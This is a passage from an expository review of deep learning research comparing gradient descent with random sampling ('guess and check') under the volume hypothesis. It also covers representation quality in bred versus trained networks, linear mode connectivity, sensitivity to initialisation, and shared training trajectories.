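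Suppose the single neuron must output 1 for the input $(1, 1)$ and $-1$ for $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Two functions fit, a copy of $x_1$ and "both inputs are 1", and they differ only on $(1, -1)$. Random parameters produce the copy 10.8% of the time and the other function 4.4% of the time, so guess and check returns the copy in $10.8/(10.8 + 4.4) \approx 71\%$ of cases. If SGD were a Bayesian sampler, 71% of its runs would also end at the copy. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind the Bayesian sampler argument requires infinitely wide networks.

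Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried guess and check on practical networks in 2022. On small image tasks, randomly sampled networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Their "volume hypothesis" holds that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that don't. If so, the path SGD takes hardly matters, and any method that finds a fit without favouring bad ones should do about as well.

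Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and attributed much of the similarity between SGD and guess and check to poor initialisation of SGD. Their main test used 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. When each initial weight was drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the usual Kaiming initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

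Starting from smaller weights doesn't help guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change how these ReLU networks classify any image. The scale matters a great deal for SGD. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is nearly flat as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. SGD then practically stops, with some images still close to the boundary. When it starts from smaller weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the training images, and this wider margin is associated with better accuracy on new images.

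Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and they ended up about as good as networks that SGD had trained from an ordinary start. In this setting, the solutions that generalise well fill only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data, and gradient descent moves towards them from a typical network that fits the data. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for small datasets, though the experiments cover only two-class problems with at most 32 examples.

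The two studies' findings on width also differed. Chiang, Ni and colleagues concluded that wider networks improve guess and check. Peleg and Hein found that width improved SGD but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the share of weight settings that fit the training data. They attribute the disagreement to how losses were made comparable in the earlier study, where each network's output was divided by a product of weight sizes. That product means different things at different widths. When they instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, the accuracy of sampled networks at a given loss fell as width increased. Their main conclusion rests on test accuracy, which doesn't require dividing the output.

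In Peleg and Hein's experiments, adding depth made guess and check perform worse, while SGD's performance stayed the same or also got worse. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

The narrowest network reached much better test accuracy when it trained on 400 images than when it trained on the smaller set, and it still fitted all 400. Its parameter space therefore contains weights that fit the small training set and generalise well, but SGD on the small set alone doesn't reach them.

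### A case where sampling provably loses

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can outperform guess and check by the largest possible margin. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The model is a product of weight matrices, $W = W_d \cdots W_1$, possibly with an activation function between them. The width $k$ is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth $d$ is the number of matrices in the product.

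A $2 \times 2$ matrix whose entries are all 1 shows the effect of width. Suppose all but the bottom-right entry are known. The matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be $W_{12}W_{21}/W_{11} = 1$. A two-layer model of width one can produce only rank-one matrices, so any random draw that closely matches the three known entries also gets the fourth nearly right. In a very wide model, each entry is the sum of many small random terms, and the four entries become independent normal variables, so matching three of them gives no information about the fourth. If each entry has variance 1, the fourth is within 0.1 of the correct value in only 5% of the draws that match the other three, the same as without any data.

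Alexander and colleagues proved that, as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Their proof covers any depth and activations with $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as tanh. For normally distributed weights, the difference between guess and check and a random draw shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Gradient descent does recover the matrix in some of these cases. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had proved that it does so for two linear layers and suitable measurements, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows.

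The comparison therefore shows that the path can be responsible for all of the generalisation, but the proof for gradient descent requires an unusually small initial variance. The variance must shrink at least as fast as $k^{-13.5}$ as the width $k$ grows, which is a factor of $10^{-27}$ at width 100. The theorem about sampling also keeps the tolerance for a fit constant as the width grows, so a much stricter tolerance might still lead to good generalisation at any given width.

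In this model, depth helps guess and check. Each random matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and over many factors one direction comes to dominate, so the product is close to rank one. Guess and check then succeeds when the target has rank one, and the probability of a poor result falls like $1/d$. This theorem assumes linear layers, rescaled weights and a rank-one target. Deep random products tend towards the same kind of matrix as the target, which may be why depth helps here but hurt in the image experiments of Peleg and Hein.

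In experiments with $5 \times 5$ matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict. The pattern also held for leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover. Ordinary ReLU was impractical to test because guess and check needed too many draws.

### From 30 to 600 examples

Other evidence supports the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and performance on new data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's group found that, at low training loss, the performance level with the largest volume was often similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

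Yang and colleagues had used far more training data than Peleg and Hein, so Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between. They trained on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Both datasets have ten classes, which made direct guess and check infeasible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. Physicists developed it to count the states of a system at each energy.

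Every weight in their networks is either $1$ or $-1$, so volume becomes a matter of counting. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm starts with the same guess for every value of $g$ and then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, and otherwise undo it.
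3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current accuracies by a factor $f > 1$.

The third step makes the search less likely to return to accuracies it has visited often, so it spreads to rarer ones. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$ and continues. When $f$ is almost 1, visits stay evenly spread only if the estimates are proportional to the true counts. A combination then gets about as many visits as one a million times more common. Several searches ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest took 645 hours.

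For settings that fit every training image, $g$ peaks so sharply that guess and check would nearly always land close to the peak, so the comparison uses the test accuracy there as the result for random sampling. The sampling, full-batch gradient descent (GD) and SGD columns give test accuracy in per cent for the smallest of the three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column gives GD's lead over sampling, in percentage points, across all three networks.

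| Dataset | Training images | Sampling | GD | SGD | GD's lead, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 25.7 to 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 11.9 to 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 21.2 to 27.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 11.3 to 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 5.4 to 11.5 |

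Pakman and colleagues conclude that the path matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's own bias matters more as data grow. From 30 to 300 images, the leads of both GD and SGD shrank sharply in every case. From 300 to 600, however, GD's lead shrank in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, and SGD's in only three.

How GD's advantage is measured also matters. As a ratio of errors, the advantage grew with the number of images on MNIST for all three networks, but shrank on Fashion-MNIST. For the smallest network on MNIST, the error under sampling was 1.7 times the error under GD with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600.

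Some narrowing of the gap between methods is also inevitable as the amount of data grows. The smallest network has $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings, and any given setting with more than 10% error has a probability below $0.9^n$ of fitting all $n$ random examples. With about 500,000 examples, almost certainly no such setting fits them all, so any method that finds a fit will have at most 10% error. The dispute is about much smaller datasets, and at 600 images gradient training still had a clear lead.

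Pakman and colleagues say that they want to isolate geometric effects, and that their networks differ from those in common use. Binary weights made the counting possible, but training them with gradients requires a workaround that stores a real number for each binary weight. The experiments combined this workaround with Adam. Their explanation of the conflicting results is plausible, but testing it would require covering both ends of the range in one kind of network.

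### How small the volume is

When a network is too large for random sampling, one can instead estimate the volume of the region around a single trained setting where the network's outputs stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and measure how far they can move in a straight line before the outputs change noticeably. They set the threshold at an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. They repeat this in many random directions and use the distances to estimate the probability that a random initialisation falls inside the region.

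For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of hitting this region with a random guess is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or nearly twelve zeros for each parameter. Guess and check would never find it, even if the volume hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is about which network training selects among those that fit the data, and gradient descent would still be needed to find any of them in a reasonable time.

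The estimate is probably too low. In a space with $N$ dimensions, volume depends on the $N$th power of the distance, so a few very long directions contribute almost everything, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sampled flatter directions more often, which raised their estimates considerably, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the true volume. The region also excludes settings elsewhere in parameter space that compute nearly the same function.

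Comparisons of volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. Its volume was larger than the normal network's until about step 30,000, but smaller by the end of training. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but doesn't test whether SGD selects regions in proportion to their volume, as the hypothesis requires.

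Scherlis and Belrose themselves think that the strongest version, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. If a bowl-shaped loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, and the starting points have a spread of 1 in both, then after one unit of time gradient flow reduces the spread to 0.37 in the first direction and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ in the second. A Bayesian posterior with the starting distribution as its prior would have spreads of 0.71 and 0.10. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker version, in which volume governs how runs divide between separate regions of low loss but not where they end within a region.

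### The same skull, bred and trained

All these comparisons are based on the networks' outputs, but two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility using networks that people had bred by hand.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time. A visitor selected one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by changing weights at random and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish pictures for others to continue breeding. The site set no target, and one of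 the lines led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce this skull. They first converted the bred network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then gave the same architecture new random weights. This second network trained for 100,000 steps on the colours of all the pixels in a $256 \times 256$ image. They call the method conventional SGD, but every step used all the pixels, so only the initial weights were random. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

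The rewriting was necessary because gradient descent on the bred network's original, sparser wiring got stuck at a poor approximation from all three random starts. The bred weights draw the skull exactly with this wiring, so this is another case where a solution exists but typical runs didn't reach it, though three runs are too few to estimate a probability.

Because the input is just a position in the picture, each hidden neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, neurons show irregular patches with fine, asymmetric detail, and the two halves of the picture match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind a unified factored representation. They call the second a fractured entangled representation,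 because it computes the same thing separately in several places and mixes things that should be independent.

Two networks with identical outputs can behave differently when a weight changes. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ with one neuron whose activation is the absolute value, or with two ReLU neurons as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. If one input weight grows by half, the first network gives $1.5|x|$, which is still symmetric, while the second becomes steeper on one side only.

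Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the skull networks by varying one weight at a time. In the bred network, some weights opened and closed the mouth, and another made one eye wink. Most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changes distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem.

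### Objections and later work

Neurons are only one way to describe what a layer computes, and a trained network could be well organised along other directions. Kumar and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's responses vary most. The trained skull network looked slightly more orderly in this analysis, but still far less so than the bred one. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on how the layer is described, and again only the bred network kept its symmetry. The disorder doesn't seem to depend on using the bred networks' unusual mix of activations, such as sines and Gaussians, because standard ReLU networks trained on the same pictures were also disorganised.

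These checks make it likely that the difference is real for the three pictures. Its cause is less clear, because breeding differs from the training runs in several ways. The bred networks began small and grew, people chose them partly for regularities such as symmetry, and nobody was trying to make a skull. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before the picture looked like a skull. Later generations built on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent worked directly toward the finished picture.

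An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the gradient. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and without human choices. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues take as a hint of the same disorder. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't claim that all forms of SGD lead to it, and they list regularisation, pruning and other architectures as possible remedies. Nurisso and colleagues' finding that gradient flow doesn't disconnect neurons without a penalty is consistent with this, since a plain loss has no term that removes structure left by the random start.

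It is also uncertain how much the internal order matters. Both skull networks get every pixel right, so the experiment can't show a difference in generalisation. Kumar and colleagues argue that the disorder would hamper later learning and the creation of new variations. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is indirect. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they acknowledge that its correct answers alone can't show whether its internal organisation improved or its training data covered more cases.

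Several works later took up the comparison. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with models that process both images and text. Changing the weights of a skull network bred this way altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most variants still looked like skulls. But the network didn't have separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth, so its organisation fell between those of the two original skull networks. Selection without humans can therefore produce part of the effect.

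*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and densities of connections. If that holds up, following gradients doesn't inevitably produce disorder, and the architecture helps determine which kind of solution a run reaches. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) returns to the butterfly, whose bred version has highly symmetric patterns in its individual hidden neurons. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such pairs of networks with identical outputs to study how they differ in later learning. It concludes, as its title indicates, that the bred kind of organisation helps a network retain what it has learned. If so, the path matters even when it leads to the same function.

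## The same network trained many times: what the start decides and what the data decide

The comparison of the two skull networks changed many things at once. A cleaner experiment trains the same architecture on the same task many times and changes one thing, such as a single weight, the scale of all the starting weights, or the training data. The result depends heavily on what one compares at the end, because two runs can reach the same loss with different weights, or the same accuracy with different mistakes.

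### The straight line between two networks

Linear interpolation compares two trained networks by mixing their weights. If the networks have final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, researchers measure the loss at $\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest rise along this line above the loss at its ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are called linearly connected.

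Two parameter settings can compute the same function, and be joined by a curve of constant loss, even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier of higher loss. The model $f(x) = uvx$ with target $f(x) = x$ is an example. Its loss is $(uv - 1)^2$, so $(u, v) = (2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at $(1.25, 1.25)$, $uv \approx 1.56$ and the loss is 0.32, but the loss stays at zero along the curve $uv = 1$ that joins them. Several groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between image classifiers trained from different random starts, a property known as mode connectivity. Straight lines between such networks usually cross a barrier.

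In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when in training the order of the data stops mattering. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own batch order and random distortions of the images. They counted the network as stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between the finished copies. They used CIFAR-10 for two of the networks. It has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, while ImageNet has 1.28 million in a thousand classes.

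| Network | Images | Copies stay linearly connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the initialisation |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, averaging copies that were split at the very start of training gave a network no better than random guessing. The accuracy of the finished networks was much more reproducible. ResNet-20 reached 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three initialisations.

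The state of the network at the split matters more than the number of training steps left. Copies that split later normally have fewer steps in which to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues gave the late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a complete training run after the split. The barriers were the same as with the shorter runs.

Stability also predicted which small networks could train well. One can shrink a trained network by deleting its smallest weights, resetting the others to their initial values and training again. A ResNet-20 cut to 16.8% of its weights this way lost 3.2 points of accuracy. With a lower learning rate (step size), a network with only 8.6% of the weights matched the accuracy of the full network trained with the same settings. The small networks matched the full ones only when they were stable to the order of the data. In the harder cases, resetting the weights to values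 from early in training, instead of their initial values, made the small networks both stable and accurate. As *Model Merging* (2026) points out, this is the same condition that determines whether two runs land in one linearly connected region. The evidence is a correlation across architectures and settings, but it suggests that a few percent of ordinary training can make a good small network reachable.

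### One changed weight

The copies in those experiments received different batches at every step after the split, so the results don't show how small a difference is enough to separate two runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained both copies on the same batches, in the same order and with the same distortions. The only difference was a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen moment. The change either followed the gradient of one extra batch or was random noise scaled like the initial weights.

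For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of 0.01% of the initial weight scale led to a large barrier at the end of training, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only changes of around 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. These runs increased the learning rate gradually over the first 2% of training, so the very sensitive phase ended while the learning rate was still rising.

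A barrier might only mean that the two copies had arranged their neurons in different orders. For example, if we average the hat function's network with a copy whose two hidden units are swapped, their input weights and biases cancel, so the average network outputs 1 everywhere, although both networks compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before interpolating, but the barriers were no lower.

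The matching algorithm doesn't always find the best order, so this result can't completely rule out reordering. But it does lower barriers somewhat between networks from unrelated starts, so it is unlikely to have missed a simple reordering here. The copies' last layers also represented the images differently, and more so when the barriers were larger. Averaging the outputs of two copies gave higher accuracy the more their representations differed, as one would expect if they made partly different mistakes.

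The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Several ordinary choices made training less sensitive, including larger batches, a slower increase in the learning rate, and a wider, shallower network. Combining the wide network with the slow increase reduced sensitivity most, but still left a barrier when the network was changed at initialisation. Adam and weight decay made training more sensitive.

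Pretrained networks tolerate much larger changes. For image classifiers, longer pretraining on one task made later training on another more stable. For BERT, however, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. Kwok and colleagues speculate that this checkpoint had fitted its pretraining text too closely. So further pretraining can make a network less stable, and there is no fixed share of training after which every network stops being sensitive to changes.

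### The scale of the starting weights

A barrier between two networks doesn't make either of them worse. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the random starting weights by a common factor to find out whether the start affects performance. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 25 values of this factor between 0.1 and 2.5, using ten seeds for each value. Each network trained for 300 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed.

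With plain SGD, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Das and colleagues call the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, after averaging over seeds, initialisation memory. It was 26.5 points for SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a recent optimiser. Training SGD for 5,000 passes left its gap almost unchanged, so stopping too soon does not explain the poor results.

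Batch normalisation probably explains part of this. It rescales the signals inside these networks to a standard spread, so multiplying the weights before it by $\alpha$ doesn't change the output. But it does divide the slopes by $\alpha$, and since the weights are also $\alpha$ times larger, the same learning rate changes their direction $\alpha^2$ times more slowly. The direction therefore changes 625 times more slowly at scale 2.5 than at scale 0.1. SGD did take far longer to fit the training data from large scales, whereas Adam took about the same time from every scale.

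### Time scales of forgetting

Das and colleagues explain the differences between optimisers with the two-parameter model $f(x) = uvx$, where the end point of gradient flow depends on the start through the conserved quantity $u^2 - v^2$. Three departures from gradient flow wear this quantity away. Each has its own clock, which adds up its strength over the $K$ steps of a run:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k<K} \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda \sum_{k<K} \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_{k<K} \eta_k.$$

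Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. $T_{\text{SGD}}$ measures the effect of taking finite steps with random batches, which is second order in the learning rate and weaker for large batches. $T_{L_2}$ measures the effect of weight decay. $T_{\text{adapt}}$ applies to Adam and similar optimizers, which break the conservation law at first order in the learning rate.

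The numbers for plain SGD follow $T_{\text{SGD}}$ quite well. The calculation ignores the decay of the learning rate, as Das and colleagues do, and assumes 300 passes for all runs except the long one:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
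| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The 5,000 passes had so little effect because they moved this clock only from 0.0007 to 0.012. A learning rate 100 times larger moves it 10,000 times as far in the same number of steps.

Weight decay has a sharper threshold. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda = 0.001$ gives $T_{L_2} \approx 0.94$, and the gap was 17.4 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 gives $T_{L_2} \approx 4.7$, and the gap fell below one point. In the two-parameter model, the share of $u^2 - v^2$ that remains is $e^{-2T_{L_2}}$, which is about 15% for $\lambda = 0.001$ and 0.01% for $\lambda = 0.005$.

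A standard tuned recipe for SGD reduced the gap to 0.0 points. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005, distorted copies of the images, and 200 passes through the data. Test accuracy was 94.2%, the highest in the study. The drop from 85.0% to 58.6% therefore depends on using a deliberately gentle form of SGD that few people would use in practice.

The gap was slightly smaller for deeper ResNets, at 24.2 points with 56 layers and 20.4 with 110. But when they started from large scales, these networks increasingly failed to fit even the training data.

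Das and colleagues offer the clocks only as an organising principle, because their derivations don't cover real ResNets. All their experiments used CIFAR-10. They also conclude that the simplicity bias of random networks, which the volume hypothesis relies on, matters less in practice than the regularisation that accumulates during training. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because with batch normalisation, rescaling most of the weights changes how fast the network learns but hardly changes which functions a random network computes. The starting bias was therefore probably similar at every scale.

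In the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, Adam made runs more sensitive to a tiny change, but here it made test accuracy depend less on the starting scale. These findings are compatible because initialisation memory compares accuracy averaged over seeds. Ten runs at each scale could end in ten regions separated by high barriers and still have the same average accuracy at every scale.

### Which orbit a network finds

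Differences between the end points of training are hard to see from outside the network in most classification tasks, but Kollias and Matzakos (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, studied a task where they are easy to see. Three equal masses can follow many kinds of repeating orbit under their mutual gravity. In the Euler family, the bodies stay on a line, and in the Lagrange family, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In the Broucke–Hadjidemetriou–Hénon (BHH) family, one body makes a large outer loop while the other two make smaller inner ones.

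Kollias and Matzakos's network takes a time as input and outputs the positions of the three bodies. Its loss adds the mismatch with 90 observations, which have 20% noise, to the violation of Newton's equations. Because of this noise and because the network receives no initial positions or velocities, many different orbits are roughly compatible with the data. After training, they used a numerical procedure to adjust the inferred state until the orbit closed exactly, and then identified the orbit's family.

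They trained 100 seeds in each of three conditions. Two conditions used observations of a Lagrange orbit and differed only in whether the initial weights came from a uniform or a normal distribution. The third used the uniform distribution with observations of a BHH orbit. The table gives the percentage of seeds that found each family:

| Family found | Lagrange data, uniform start | Lagrange data, normal start | BHH data, uniform start |
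|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange | 71 | 65 | 38 |
| Euler | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| BHH-like | 12 | 13 | 28 |
| Other | 6 | 11 | 17 |

Changing the data shifted the distribution far more than chance would explain ($\chi^2 = 22.94$ with 3 degrees of freedom, $p < 0.001$). Changing the initialisation scheme made no detectable difference ($\chi^2 = 1.775$, $p = 0.62$). Within each column, where the data and the scheme are fixed, the seed still determines which family a run finds. In an earlier pair of runs, one for each scheme, one ended at an Euler orbit and the other at a Lagrange orbit. From that pair alone, one could easily have inferred that the scheme selects the family.

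The finding about initialisation is limited because the comparison changed only the shape of the distribution. Both schemes are versions of Xavier initialisation with the same mean and variance. The experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that scale is more likely to matter. The sample is also small for detecting modest effects. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in the Lagrange share, 71% against 65%, runs from about $-7$ to 19 percentage points. Kollias and Matzakos say that the experiment would have missed small effects.

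The data don't fully determine the outcome either. Runs trained on BHH observations still found Lagrange orbits most often, so some families seem easier to reach regardless of the data. Some runs also found the same family as the training orbit but a different orbit within it. The Lagrange orbit in the data had an eccentricity (a measure of elongation) of 0.76, while the 71 Lagrange orbits in the first column ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. One run in the second column, counted under "other", found the figure-eight, an orbit in which all three bodies follow the same curve, and matched its known period to seven digits.

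Many of the unusual orbits were also worse solutions to the training problem. In the first column, the average training loss was 0.27 for runs that found Lagrange orbits and 0.48 for runs that found Euler orbits. In the "other" group, the numerical adjustment changed the network's inferred state by 58% on average, and Kollias and Matzakos don't count those orbits as discoveries of the network.

### Why loss curves repeat

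Training a large network twice usually produces almost the same loss curve, despite this sensitivity. *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension* (Benning and Döring, 2026) proves a theorem that may explain why. It covers methods that build each step from the gradients seen so far, such as gradient descent and momentum, on a random loss landscape. As the number of parameters grows, the loss at each step approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the random start or the particular landscape.

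The principle also holds in a much simpler landscape, where the loss is the average square of the first half of a model's $N$ weights. All the weights start as draws from a standard normal distribution. Each step halves the weights in the first half and leaves the others unchanged. After $k$ steps, the loss is $4^{-k}$ times the average of $N/2$ squared normal draws. Across runs, the standard deviation of this average is 63% of its mean with 10 weights but only 0.2% with a million, so with a million weights all the loss curves look the same.

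The second half of the weights never moves, so two runs end with unrelated random numbers there. With a million weights, the two end points are almost exactly at right angles, as far apart as two unrelated random points. If the second half affected outputs only on inputs outside the training data, the two networks would also behave differently on those inputs, and the difference would not appear in their nearly identical loss curves.

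Benning and Döring assume an isotropic Gaussian random landscape, meaning that its statistics are the same in every direction from the origin but may change with distance from it. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) presents evidence against assuming that the statistics are the same everywhere. Under the isotropic assumption, the starting scale can still affect training, because it sets how far from the origin training starts. A million random weights drawn at one scale start at almost the same distance in every run, but the experiments of Das and colleagues changed that distance by a factor of up to 25.

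Isotropy is a strong assumption for a neural network, because weights in the first and last layers have very different roles. The theorem is good evidence that high dimension alone can make loss curves repeat, but weaker evidence that it explains the repetition in any particular network. Benning and Döring also note that people who automate the choice of training settings rely on this regularity when they run each setting only once. A single run would be risky for a task like sparse parity, where only a minority of runs succeeded within the time limit in some of Barak and colleagues' small networks.

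### A shared path through predictions

Comparing the networks' predictions avoids the problem that different weights can compute the same function. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared predictions across 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation and seed. They saved each run about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 networks.

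They described each network by the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. If two networks assign probabilities $p_c$ and $q_c$ to the classes of one image, their distance on that image is

$$-\ln \sum_c \sqrt{p_c q_c},$$

and the total distance is the average over images. The distance from a network to the correct labels is then exactly half its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.

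Two networks with the same loss are therefore equally far from the correct labels, but they can be far from each other. Suppose there are two images and two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.5 on the other, and network B does the reverse. Both networks have the same loss and are 0.20 from the correct labels, but they are 0.11 from each other.

Real networks used little of this freedom. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure of the distances among all the saved networks, and 50 for 98%. On test images the figures were 63% and 95%. Runs with the same configuration and different seeds followed very similar paths. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when Mao and colleagues trained them on the correct labels. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Larger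 networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but moved along it faster.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since nearly all the runs begin close to equal probabilities for every class and end close to the correct labels. The route between them is more informative. It differed from the shortest one, along which all images would improve at the same rate, and Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks learned easy images first and confusing ones late. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task rather than to a lack of flexibility in the networks, citing linear models that behave similarly. The equation $du/dt = -K(u - y)$ for very wide networks is consistent with this. If the outputs $u$ start near zero, their path depends only on the labels $y$ and the matrix $K$, which is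 almost the same for every random start.

Networks that follow the shared path can still differ greatly in performance. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, the median test error was 9.6% for a large ResNet and 39.7% for a fully connected network, although their median training errors were 0.0% and 1.5%. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistake. For a fixed architecture, the seed seems to affect the weights much more than the predictions on familiar kinds of images.

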